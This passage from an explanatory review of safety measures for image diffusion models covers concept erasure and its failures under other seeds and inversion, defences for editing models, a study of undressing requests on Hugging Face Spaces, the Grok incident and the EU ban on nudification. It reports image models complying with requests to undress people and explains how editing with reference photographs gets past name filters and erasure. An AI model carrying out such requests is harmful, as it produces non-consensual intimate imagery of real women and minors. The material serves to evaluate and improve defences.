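Real starting arrays have thousands of values and no such simple cut-off, so researchers have to look for failures by sampling. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, did this with 200 nudity prompts from Six-CD, a public benchmark for concept removal. They ran each prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the benchmark's fixed seed, then with 20 random seeds, and counted an image as a failure if a nudity detector scored it above 0.5.

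They tested the unmodified model and nine defences. Eight of the defences change the model's weights, and the ninth, SAFREE, works at run time. In the table, "after a pass" is the share of images that showed nudity when prompts that had produced none with the fixed seed were run with other seeds.

| Defence | Failures, one seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
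| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| SAFREE | 41.0% | 35.9% | 31% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| EAP | 32.5% | 28.6% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| Receler | 19.5% | 17.3% | 12% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

The last column ranges from 1 to 55 per cent, and Komaei Koma and colleagues call the gap between a clean test and later failures a "safety illusion". Forget-Me-Not had the 55 per cent figure, but it had already failed on 76 per cent of the prompts with the fixed seed, so hardly anyone would have thought that model safe. The figures for ESD, ACE and Receler are more worrying in practice, because a developer might release a model with their one-seed results. SalUn did best but damaged ordinary pictures most, with a Fréchet distance of 23.0 against 17.8 for the unmodified model.

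The overall failure rates hardly depend on the number of seeds. ESD failed on 28 of 200 images (14.0 per cent) with one seed and on 510 of 4,000 (12.75 per cent) with 20 seeds. For six of the nine defences, the one-seed test gave the higher rate. Similar overall rates are expected if the fixed seed is an ordinary random draw, since errors on individual prompts largely cancel out over 200 prompts. One seed is adequate for comparing two methods on a large set of prompts, but it gives much less information about any particular prompt.

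By a rough estimate from the published figures, a prompt that fails the one-seed test would pass about half the time with another seed. ESD passed 172 prompts with the fixed seed, and a 7 per cent failure rate on those accounts for about 240 of its 510 failures. The other 270 or so must come from the 28 prompts that had failed, and they make up just under half of the images for those prompts.

The 7 per cent is a share of images, and the failures could be spread evenly or unevenly across prompts. If all 172 prompts failed at that rate, each would have a 77 per cent chance of producing nudity at least once in 20 tries. If a few prompts caused nearly all the failures, most of the others would be safe, and blocking those few would solve much of the problem.

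Testing a prompt with 20 seeds also leaves a lot of uncertainty about its failure rate. Even if all 20 images are clean, the rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean images per prompt, which is practical for a short list of important prompts but not for a benchmark of thousands.

### Training on the noise that still fails

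Komaei Koma and colleagues blame how erasure methods choose their training examples. These methods draw starting noise at random, generate images for the unwanted concept and adjust the weights. As the erasure takes hold, less of this starting noise still produces the concept, so more of the updates use images that were already harmless. Training for longer isn't a good solution because every update can also damage the rest of the model.

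Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, concentrates the updates on the starting noise that still causes trouble. It aims for the distribution

U(x_T | c) = N(x_T) · A(x_T, c) / Z(c)

where N is the ordinary bell curve, A is a classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the image grown from x_T shows the concept, and Z is the average of A over all starting noise. Nobody can sample from U directly, since finding A requires generating the image first. The program therefore draws 20 ordinary starting arrays, generates their images with the current model and gives each one the weight

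w_i = A_i / (average of A over the 20 + γ)

The small constant γ prevents division by zero once the concept is almost gone. The program then trains on the four arrays with the highest weights, using the loss of the erasure method it is used with.

If two of the 20 images score 0.9 and the other 18 score 0.05, the average is 0.135. The two then get weights of about 6.7 and the rest get about 0.37, so each failing array counts 18 times as much as a harmless one.

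The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with and without the new sampling. A detector other than the one used in training classified the images.

| Erasure method | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures after a pass | Fréchet distance | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8% → 5.0% | 7% → 2% | 18.5 → 18.3 | 4.5 → 7.5 hours |
| ACE | 12.3% → 1.5% | 4% → 0.5% | 18.5 → 19.0 | 4.7 → 7.3 hours |
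| EAP | 28.6% → 16.0% | 25% → 10% | 16.7 → 17.8 | 3.4 → 4.3 hours |
| Receler | 17.3% → 8.2% | 12% → 6% | 18.7 → 17.3 | 4.5 → 7.0 hours |

Failures fell by 44 to 88 per cent. The extra training took at most a few hours and changed ordinary pictures little. The improved models also resisted adversarial prompts better.

Five human raters judged images from 100 of the prompts and also found less nudity with the new sampling, but their rates differed considerably from the detector's. They saw nudity in 24 per cent of ESD's images before the change, nearly twice the detector's rate on the full set, and in under 3 per cent after it. For Receler, their rate fell only from 33 to 22 per cent. The size of the benefit for a given method is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

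Most of the method's gain seems to come from weighting the starting arrays, and relatively little from searching for rare bad noise. In a further experiment, the program drew only four arrays and trained on all four, so it could weight them but not choose them from a larger pool. ESD's failures still fell from 510 to 238, compared with 201 for the standard version, which picks four out of 20. A pool of 20 is also too small to find very rare noise reliably. If only 2 per cent of starting arrays still produce the concept, about two pools in three will contain none of them.

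For everyday objects, the original methods had already reduced recognition of the erased object to about 1 per cent or less. The new sampling raised that rate slightly for three of the four methods, but the models drew other objects better. With Receler, accuracy on the other objects rose from 72.5 to 79.9 per cent.

The gains on transformers were smaller. Adding the new sampling to an existing erasure method for each model reduced failures from 31 to 23 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 25 to 18 per cent on FLUX.1 [dev]. These gains can't be compared directly with those on Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the underlying erasure methods differ too. FLUX.1 [dev] failed on 39 per cent of such prompts with no erasure, but a failure rate of 18 per cent is still far from safe.

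### Inversion

Because a deterministic sampler follows a fixed path from noise to image, it is possible to estimate which starting noise would produce an existing image, a process called inversion. People mostly use inversion to edit images, but some also use it to test whether a concept has been erased from a model. They argue that if a model can still reproduce an image of a church from some starting noise after the concept "church" was erased, it must still contain information about what churches look like.

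*M-ErasureBench* ran this test on three erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The targets were ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships, rather than unsafe content. The table gives the share of images in which a detector found the erased object. In the two middle columns, the erased model ran with the null prompt, starting from noise obtained by inversion with either the erased model itself or the original model. The last column adds a defence to the test that used the erased model's own inversion.

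| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Noise from the erased model | Noise from the original model | Noise from the erased model, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 92.9% | 57.3% | 35.1% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 54.5% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 42.2% |

Receler's adversarial training had worked well against adversarial prompts, but it gave no protection in the second column's test. This is unsurprising, since the training dealt with text and the test uses none.

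The defence, called IRECE, interrupts the run once, roughly a fifth of the way through. It uses the denoiser's attention to find the parts of the latent that match the erased concept and replaces them with fresh noise:

x* = (1 − M)·x + M·ξ

The mask M is 1 in those parts and 0 elsewhere, and ξ is new random noise. At that point the latent is still about 96 per cent noise by variance, so the replacement blends in and the denoiser can generate something else there. The rest of the picture mostly stays the same. In some classes the object disappeared, and in others different content replaced it.

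IRECE lowered the rates by 40 to 58 percentage points (the paper's abstract reports only "up to 40%"), but they remained well above those for ordinary prompts. Cars were especially persistent, appearing in 63 per cent of ESD's images even with the defence. IRECE also has to be given the concept to look for.

### An untrained network as a control

A model's ability to redraw a picture does not by itself prove that it has retained knowledge of the picture's content. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied standard inversion to a network with random weights that had never seen an image, and a classifier still recognized the target in 86 per cent of the results for Taylor Swift's face and 48 per cent for Van Gogh's style. They therefore added a consistency requirement, which penalizes a path if the latent's overall magnitude falls far below what the forward process would produce.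 With this requirement, recognition on the untrained network fell to zero for both targets, while erased models still reproduced nudity in 92 per cent of cases, averaged over eight erasure methods.

A network that has learned nothing can pass the test, because the starting array can already contain the picture. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the network always predicts zero noise. A DDIM step then only rescales the latent, so inversion shrinks the picture and generation enlarges it again. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the supposed starting noise would be the picture itself at 6.8 per cent of its original strength. In the two-group example, inversion would turn +1 into 0.068 and generation would turn it back into +1, although an ideal denoiser sends 0.068 to the allowed image.

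Such a case can be detected by its magnitude. Genuine starting noise for Stable Diffusion has 16,384 values whose squares add up to 16,384, give or take a few hundred. The squares of the shrunken picture would add up to about 76. Xiang and colleagues observed the same kind of collapse in their untrained network, so this is a plausible explanation of what happened there.

The control also undermines their own earlier method, TINA, which scored 88 and 60 per cent on the untrained network. It casts similar doubt on the figures above 90 per cent in M-ErasureBench, which had no untrained control and used the same erased model to estimate the noise and redraw the picture. The results with the original model's noise are harder to dismiss, because a network that always predicts zero would only enlarge that noise and return static. To redraw the object, the erased model has to follow much the same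 denoising path as the original.

This reading would explain UCE's 95 per cent. Its word-by-word edits should leave the null-prompt predictions almost unchanged, so the original model's path still works. ESD's lower figure suggests that its training changed those predictions more.

Xiang and colleagues call even their stricter requirement weak, because it checks only the overall magnitude of the latent and not whether the array otherwise looks like noise. They also ran the control on only two targets. The larger problem is that the control, an untrained network, can't draw anything, whereas an erased model can still draw people, buildings and brushstrokes. Inversion is useful for editing because a good model can rebuild photographs it never saw in training, so redrawing a particular face may require only a general ability to draw faces. As with retraining, the right control is a model that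 never learned the concept.

Xiang and colleagues fed recovered noise for four erased objects into models treated with ESD. The models' internal activity formed a separate cluster for each object, even though the noise itself did not. This shows that the models process the four kinds of noise differently. But the pictures the noise was recovered from differ in many ways besides the object, so the clusters may reflect those other differences rather than knowledge of the objects.

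The claim that erased models often keep the concept doesn't depend on inversion, however. Random starting noise contains no picture, so when ESD produces nudity from an ordinary seed, the content must come from the prompt and the weights. The seed experiment is clearer evidence of retained ability than a rebuilt image, although its rates are much lower. Lu and colleagues' finding that erased models will finish a picture begun by another model also supports the claim.

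### How likely ordinary sampling is to meet such noise

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reports that models can still reproduce images of a concept that has been erased from them, starting from noise of high likelihood, and that many different noise arrays lead back to the same image. High likelihood means only that an array looks like an ordinary draw from the bell curve, so it doesn't show that a user is likely to draw one of these arrays by accident. Similarly, every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally likely, but the chance of dealing a particular one is tiny.

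In the paper's measurements for the tench, a fish used as a standard test object, the arrays that led to the same image had an average cosine distance of 0.69, or a similarity of 0.31. Two independent random arrays of 16,384 values have a similarity of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/128, so 0.31 is about 40 standard deviations away. The chance that a random array would be as similar to a given recovered array as the recovered arrays are to one another is below one in 10^300.

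Ordinary sampling will therefore practically never hit the noise that inversion finds for a given picture. It can still hit other noise that leads to a different picture of the same concept, and the only way to find out how often is to generate images from many seeds. The two rates can be very far apart. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, an image model built on a transformer. Ordinary prompting then produced no parachutes in 50 attempts, while inverted noise produced 42 out of 50. (Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.)

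For a hosted service, letting users choose a seed is much less risky than letting them supply the starting array. Software commonly stores a seed in at most 64 bits, which allows about 2 × 10^19 different arrays, far too few for any of them to be close to a chosen inverted one. Repeated attempts with ordinary seeds are a more realistic problem, because most services let users ask for another version of a picture, usually with a new seed. At ESD's rate of 7 per cent, a prompt that looked safe the first time would be more likely than not to produce nudity within ten further attempts. A service that reports only the failure rate per image therefore understates a persistent user's chance of seeing an unsafe one.

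## Starting from a photograph: image editing

Editing software can use an existing picture in simpler ways than inversion. Older tools mix the picture with noise and start denoising from the mixture. Many current models instead start from pure noise and give the denoiser the picture as a separate input at every step.

### Noising a photograph part of the way

Meng, He and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *SDEdit* that the reverse process can begin at any noise level, not only at pure noise. Their method mixes a picture with noise, using the forward formula's weights √ᾱ and √(1−ᾱ), and denoises the result. They mostly used rough paintings made of coloured strokes. The noise hides the strokes' unnatural edges but leaves the overall arrangement, and the denoiser fills in realistic detail. More noise makes the result look more real but less like the painting. They also proved an upper limit on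 how far the result can move from the original picture, which rises with the noise level. Their models took no prompt, but a text-to-image model can run the same procedure with one, and the prompt then influences every denoising step.

Suppose a person in a photograph wears a blue scarf and the prompt asks for a red one. Changing the scarf alters 100 latent values by 0.2 each, while swapping the person's face for another particular face would alter 900 values by 0.3 each. The distance is then 2 between the two scarves and 9 between the two faces. Suppose also that the prompt by itself makes a red scarf 20 times as likely as a blue one. As before, the separation is the distance divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

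| ᾱ | Weight of the photograph | Weight of the noise | Separation of the scarves | Separation of the faces | Chance of a red scarf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 6 | 27 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 | 9 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 3 | 94% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For typical noise, a separation of s multiplies the odds of a change by about exp(−s²/2). At ᾱ = 0.5 this factor is 1/7.4 for the scarf, so the prompt's odds of 20 to 1 fall to 2.7 to 1. The prompt doesn't mention the face, so it doesn't make a change to the face more or less likely. Even at ᾱ = 0.1, the original face is still about 90 times as likely as the other one.

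The person's identity is less likely to survive than that figure suggests, because the model can draw many other faces, some only slightly different from the original. The person's pose and position involve more of the latent and survive more noise. In Li and Chen's experiments, which used the same procedure, portraits mostly kept the person's apparent gender down to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.03, well below the 0.11 at ᾱ = 0.1. But a picture with the same pose and apparent gender can still show a different person.

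The user therefore faces a tradeoff between keeping the person and changing the rest. A mask avoids much of this problem. The user marks the region to change, and the program restores everything outside it, so a face outside the region stays unchanged. Meng and colleagues describe a version of this, and commercial photo-editing programs have similar functions for filling in part of a picture. Apps that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes have used the same technique.

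### The photograph as a reference

*Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how FLUX.1 Kontext, a newer editing model, turns a photograph into tokens and appends them to the tokens of the picture it is making. Each image token has a position given by three numbers. The first is 0 for the new picture and 1 for the photograph, and the other two are the row and column. Joint attention then lets every patch of the new picture draw on any patch of the photograph.

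The new picture starts as pure noise, but the photograph stays intact throughout the run. This mostly removes the older method's tradeoff, because the model can redraw a whole scene and still copy the face from the photograph. For a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture, a reference of the same size adds another 4,096 tokens.

Yang and colleagues measured the model's attention, averaged over ten prompts. When the model generated a picture from text alone, the text influenced it mainly in the first three steps, after which the patches of the new picture mostly attended to one another. In editing, attention from the new picture to the reference dominated for most of the run, and the written instruction had less influence. Ten prompts is a small sample, but one would expect this pattern from a model trained to preserve whatever an instruction doesn't mention.

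A text-to-image model can draw a particular person from a name only if it has learned to connect the name with a face, which gives most private people some protection. To get past this, someone had to train a variant of the model on pictures of the person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied thousands of downloadable variants on the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai to see how accessible such deepfakes had become. An editing model needs no extra training because the photograph already shows the person, and the prompt doesn't have to name them.

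Starting from a photograph weakens several of the defences already discussed. The instruction needn't name anyone, so a filter for celebrities' names doesn't catch it, and erasing a name from the weights doesn't stop the model copying a face from the photograph. Retraining the text encoder changes only the vectors for the words. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a half-finished picture was often enough to bring back an erased concept, and a reference photograph gives the denoiser even more information.

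### Defences tested on edited pictures

Yang and colleagues tested five existing defences on image generation with FLUX.1-dev and image editing with FLUX.1 Kontext. Four of them (UCE, DES, ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion) were developed for older text-to-image models. The fifth, EraseAnything, adapts erasure to FLUX by combining fine-tuning with changes to attention. The generation tests used 854 sexual prompts from I2P and 1,039 adversarial prompts. The editing tests started from unsafe pictures that FLUX.1-dev had generated from those prompts. The table gives the number of finished pictures in which a detector found nudity.

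| Defence | Generation, I2P | Generation, adversarial | Editing, I2P | Editing, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 449 | 175 | 402 |
| UCE | 53 | 239 | 102 | 397 |
| DES | 81 | 242 | 115 | 390 |
| ESD | 48 | 193 | 94 | 397 |
| EraseAnything | 86 | 265 | 97 | 400 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 46 | 220 | 69 | 319 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 40 | 97 | 46 | 151 |

The five older defences reduced unsafe generation by 41 to 57 per cent on the adversarial prompts. When the model edited pictures generated from those prompts, four of the five achieved reductions of 3 per cent or less. Safe Latent Diffusion achieved 21 per cent, perhaps because it corrects the predicted picture instead of changing how the model responds to words. The older defences did better on the I2P pictures, so they can help with editing, but a good score on text prompts is weak evidence that a defence will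 work on a difficult reference picture.

Yang and colleagues' method, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), detects unsafe content in the new picture, wherever that content came from. They first generate two unsafe pictures and store the internal vectors of the 29 patches that show nudity. During a run, UVR compares each of the new picture's patches with these vectors and flags any that are similar enough. It then drops isolated patches, keeps the larger connected regions and widens them slightly.

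For each flagged patch i, the program then changes the output of the attention step:

output = (1−α)·Σ_j softmax(λ_ij·a_ij)·v_j + α·ε

Here a_ij is the attention score between patch i and token j, v_j is that token's value, and ε is random noise. The factor λ is below 1 for text and reference tokens, and above 1 for safe patches of the new picture. The noise term, with weight α, applies only in the first few steps, when unsafe content begins to form.

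For example, suppose that a flagged patch has an attention score of 4 with an unsafe patch of the reference and 2 with a safe neighbour. If these were the only two tokens, the reference patch would get 88 per cent of the attention. With made-up factors of 0.5 for the reference patch and 1.5 for the neighbour, the scores become 2 and 3, and the reference patch's share drops to 27 per cent. The model then fills the flagged patch mostly from its safe surroundings.

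UVR reduced unsafe edits by 74 per cent on the I2P pictures and 62 per cent on the adversarial ones. The paper's headline "erase rates", 91 per cent for generation and 77 per cent for editing, are less informative. The generation figure is the share of all 1,039 adversarial prompts that gave a safe picture, which was already 57 per cent for the undefended model. The editing figure roughly matches the result on the easier I2P pictures, and the equivalent for the adversarial ones is 66 per cent.

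With UVR, scores for how well pictures matched their prompts hardly changed on ordinary captions or harmless edits. At 28 steps, FLUX.1-dev took 19 seconds per picture without a defence. With UVR it took 21 seconds if the picture was safe and 25 if it was not, and with Safe Latent Diffusion it took 31. Applying the noise at every step, instead of only the early ones, cut the failure rate on adversarial generation from 9.3 to 0.8 per cent. But when weapons were the target, the pictures then matched their prompts noticeably less well. Yang and colleagues also warn that too much suppression leaves visible flaws.

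The method also worked on other content, though unevenly. For blood, the failure rate fell from 68 to 33 per cent in generation and from about 66 to 1 per cent in editing. Editing probably improved more because the reference supplied the blood in that test, so weakening the reference's influence prevented most of the failures.

The editing results are also hard to apply to fake nudes, because all the starting pictures were already unsafe. Someone who wants to undress a person starts from a harmless photograph, so the nudity has to come from the instruction and the model's weights. UVR might still catch it, since it examines the new picture and its generation results show that it can stop nudity that comes from text. But weakening attention to a harmless photograph might make the new picture look less like the person without removing the nudity. The published comparison doesn't include this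 case, though it most needs testing.

Yang and colleagues recommend UVR for content that is clearly unacceptable in any context. They say that cases that depend on intent or use need human oversight or context-aware moderation. Questions of consent belong in the second group, because a picture made with permission can look exactly like one made without it.

### What users asked of editing tools on Hugging Face

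Hugging Face hosts Spaces, small web apps that run a model in the browser without any installation. Bouchaud and Semenzin (July 2026) investigated these apps for the non-profit AI Forensics in *Unmoderated by Design*. They collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 per task, and used a language model to examine the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3 per cent of these showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Most of the apps with an output check used Stable Diffusion's image filter.

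Bouchaud identified the nine models behind the top image-editing Spaces and tested whether the models themselves would refuse an unsafe request. He uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each model directly to undress the person. Seven complied, which makes the missing checks matter more. He did not disguise the request, so even a simple check on the prompt would probably have stopped it.

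IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* called these the nine most popular editing models on Hugging Face, but the selection followed the site's ranking of Spaces by relevance. One request to each model shows that the ability is easy to find. It can't give a reliable failure rate, and a model that refused once might comply on another attempt.

To find out what people request, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded submissions and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they logged 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

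- 73 per cent of the requests were sexual.
- 83 per cent of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women.
- 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests targeted a minor.
- 3.6 per cent of all requests involved a recognizable person.

By these figures, about 650 of the 1,081 requests aimed to sexualize someone in a picture, and about 50 would have produced child sexual abuse material if a model had carried them out. Few of the people were recognizable, which fits how editing models work, since a user needs only a photograph of the person. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people rather than AI-generated ones.

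Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound for Spaces of this kind, because theirs were not advertised for sexual content. That may be true, but other factors could have raised the figure. People refused by a moderated service may have been especially likely to try an unfamiliar tool, and someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and sent it again. The researchers deliberately logged no accounts or addresses, which protected users' privacy. The percentages therefore describe requests, not users, and a few persistent users could have sent many of the requests.

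Hugging Face's policy already forbids sexual content made without consent. A 5 August update to AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. A host could run such a test before a Space goes public. A letter dated 30 July on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) had asked Hugging Face what review image-editing Spaces undergo before they go public.

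### Grok and the EU ban

Hosted services with a single operator can fail in the same way. In January 2026, users of X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in pictures that other people had posted. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which cites Politico, the results included a fake image of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

X first limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. It then announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. xAI has not published how Grok's image model takes in a photograph, so outsiders can't tell from these events which mechanism was at work, or whether the company changed the model or only the checks around it. Either way, an advantage of central control is that the operator can change the rules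 for every user at once.

The outrage over Grok helped bring about a ban in the European Union. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for revising the AI Act did not include one. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Council, which represents the member states, introduced the ban in March 2026, and the European Parliament added an equivalent.

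The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It covers video and audio too, and a separate clause bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to a provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service, in two situations:

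- The provider intends the system to produce such material.
- Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

The second situation matters for general editing models. Providers may develop a model technically capable of making such images, but they need safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Providers must also account for foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical changes, and correct misuse they observe or others report.

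The ban doesn't cover realistic, partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it probably doesn't apply to the image of Busch in a bikini. X's announced restriction goes further on revealing clothing. The ban also doesn't cover edits to an existing intimate picture that don't increase exposure or change the sexual activity shown, which may include many of the edits in Yang and colleagues' test. The law is aimed mainly at edits that start with a clothed person. Apps for trying on clothes remain legal if they expose no intimate parts or have the person's consent.

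The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce it, with fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. On the first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services.

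Enforcement had barely begun at that point. UA.News cites a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for supervising the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

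The law is also unclear about how much it requires of developers who release their weights. Under the regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable for the system and the way it was released, with open-source releases given as an example. A developer's right to rely on a filter at all could depend on whether deleting it from downloaded software counts as a "significant technical modification". The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

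## What a filter can see in latent space and in the finished image

Under the EU regulation, output filtering is one of the safeguards a provider can use. But a latent diffusion model produces a picture only at the very end. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion 1 works on a latent of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. Each position in the latent represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels with four numbers instead of 192 colour values.

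The networks that compress and decode the picture are together called an autoencoder, and newer autoencoders compress less. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also shrink each side by a factor of 8, but they keep 16 numbers per position, which preserves fine detail better. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3,145,728 colour values, and its latent has 262,144 numbers, a twelfth as many.

An ordinary image classifier expects red, green and blue values, so it can't use either kind of latent. Developers can train a classifier on latents instead, but *FlowGuard* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that latents differ too much in shape and statistics between models for one detector to work on all of them. The decoder takes no prompt and adds no protection, since it turns disallowed latents into pixels as faithfully as allowed ones.

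### Three places for a check

A service can check the prompt before generation, the half-formed picture during it, or the decoded picture afterwards.

| Check | Information available | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, before generation | The words and their embedding | Very low, and a refusal saves the whole run | Content that comes from the starting noise or from associations the model has learned |
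| Intermediate state, during generation | Layout and main subjects | A small classifier, and often some decoding, at each step checked | Small details, and anything that forms after the last check |
| Decoded picture, after generation | Everything visible | The whole run, plus an image classifier | Harm that depends on consent or context, and pictures the classifier misjudges |

An early check leaves time to correct the picture, which is a better reason for it than saving computation, the benefit researchers often cite. Stopping a 50-step run after five steps saves 90 per cent of the denoising for that picture. But if two requests in 100 are unsafe, the service as a whole saves less than 2 per cent, and it has to run the check on the other 98 too.

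### Why early estimates show layout but not detail

Because the clean estimate averages the pictures that could still result, it is sharp where they agree and blurred where they differ.

If two versions of a picture are equally likely and differ in only one respect, an ideal denoiser's clean estimate is a blend of the two. For typical noise, the correct version has a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−s²/2)), where s is their separation, measured as before. The table applies this formula to two earlier examples: the bright and dark pictures, which differ slightly in all 16,384 latent values, and the small detail that changes 100 values by 0.2 each.

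| ᾱ | Step of 1,000, Stable Diffusion | Weight of the correct brightness | Weight of the correct detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 935 | 96% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 675 | almost 100% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 355 | almost 100% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 95 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At ᾱ = 0.1, a filter could easily tell whether the picture will be bright or dark, but the detail is a 56-to-44 blend of two possible versions and would look like a smudge. A better classifier would hardly help, because the estimate barely shows which version will appear. Even with a deterministic sampler, where the noisy latent already determines the outcome, finding that outcome takes the rest of the run. An early check is therefore better suited to detecting a nude figure that fills the frame than a hate symbol on a badge.

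### Reading the predicted noise

*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents In-Generation Detection (IGD), in which a five-layer network takes the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of a 50-step run and classifies it as safe or unsafe. This requires no decoding.

Predicted noise may seem an odd place to look for content. But rearranging the formula for the clean estimate gives

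ε_θ = (x_t − √ᾱ_t·x̂_0) / √(1−ᾱ_t)

so the predicted noise contains the clean estimate with its sign reversed. That early in the run, the estimate is present at only about a tenth of its full strength. A network that combines 16,384 values can still pick up so weak a signal.

The researchers trained the network on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 captions of everyday photographs, but no adversarial prompts. The network classified 91 per cent of prompts correctly in the test with ordinary unsafe prompts and 94 per cent in the test with adversarial ones. The best of seven text filters averaged 65 per cent. Adversarial prompts had different text embeddings from ordinary unsafe prompts, but the predicted noise was similar, which would explain why the network worked on adversarial prompts without being trained on them.

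The comparison exaggerates the advantage over text filters. OpenAI's moderation service classified only 62 per cent of prompts correctly, yet it gave a random unsafe prompt a higher risk score than a random safe one 91 per cent of the time. A different cut-off would have made it much more accurate.

IGD's accuracy is also uncertain. As with SafeGuider, the network may have partly learned to recognize the style of the unsafe prompts. It also learned to treat every I2P prompt as unsafe, although many of them produce harmless images.

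Even an accuracy of 91 per cent would be too low for automatic blocking. If the filter misclassified safe and unsafe requests at the same rate, a service with 20 unsafe requests in every 1,000 would block 18 of them along with about 88 harmless ones.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes a detector that reads the output of early denoising steps and reuses the U-Net's trained cross-attention weights. The paper reports about the same accuracy as filters on finished images, with much less computation. But reusing those weights ties the detector to one architecture, so an operator that offers several models would need to train and maintain a detector for each.

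### A very small decoder

FlowGuard is an attempt to solve that problem. It converts every model's latents into rough colour pictures, so that one detector can examine them all. The normal decoder is too slow and uses too much memory to run at many steps, so FlowGuard replaces it with a linear formula:

x̂ = W·z + b

Here z is the latent, and W and b are numbers chosen to make the result as close as possible to the real decoder's output. The smallest version has 12 parameters, exactly enough to calculate red, green and blue each as a weighted sum of the four numbers at each latent position. The largest has about 310,000. Jinghan Yang and colleagues found that 100 pairs of latents and pictures were enough to fit the formula, and that it produced recognizable 128-by-128-pixel pictures.

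They justify the approximation by noting that any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. This argument is weak, since the latents of two different pictures can be far apart. The reconstructions are better evidence, because they suggest that the latent is still laid out like the picture, with each position holding mainly the colours of its own block.

FlowGuard decodes the noisy latent rather than an estimate of the clean one, so its rough images are very noisy. It filters out the finest patterns, which contain much of the noise but little of the image. The detector is trained first on clean images and late steps, and earlier, noisier steps are gradually added. An extra penalty encourages the detector to give the same answer at every step of a run. This makes its output steadier, but it also discourages lower confidence at early steps, where the detector should be less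 certain.

The researchers tested FlowGuard on nine models and report an F1 score more than 30 per cent higher than that of existing methods. F1 falls when a detector misses unsafe images or flags safe ones. FlowGuard kept its advantage on models it was not trained on, although each new model needs its own linear decoder. Ordinary image classifiers did little better than chance on the noisy pictures.

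The linear decoder cut peak memory use by over 97 per cent and the time to convert latents from 8.1 seconds to 0.2. The time saved will vary widely with the hardware and the size of the job. In the study described next, a complete run took under two seconds on harmless prompts, even though the program used the normal decoder to check up to ten steps.

### Checking the clean estimate and starting again

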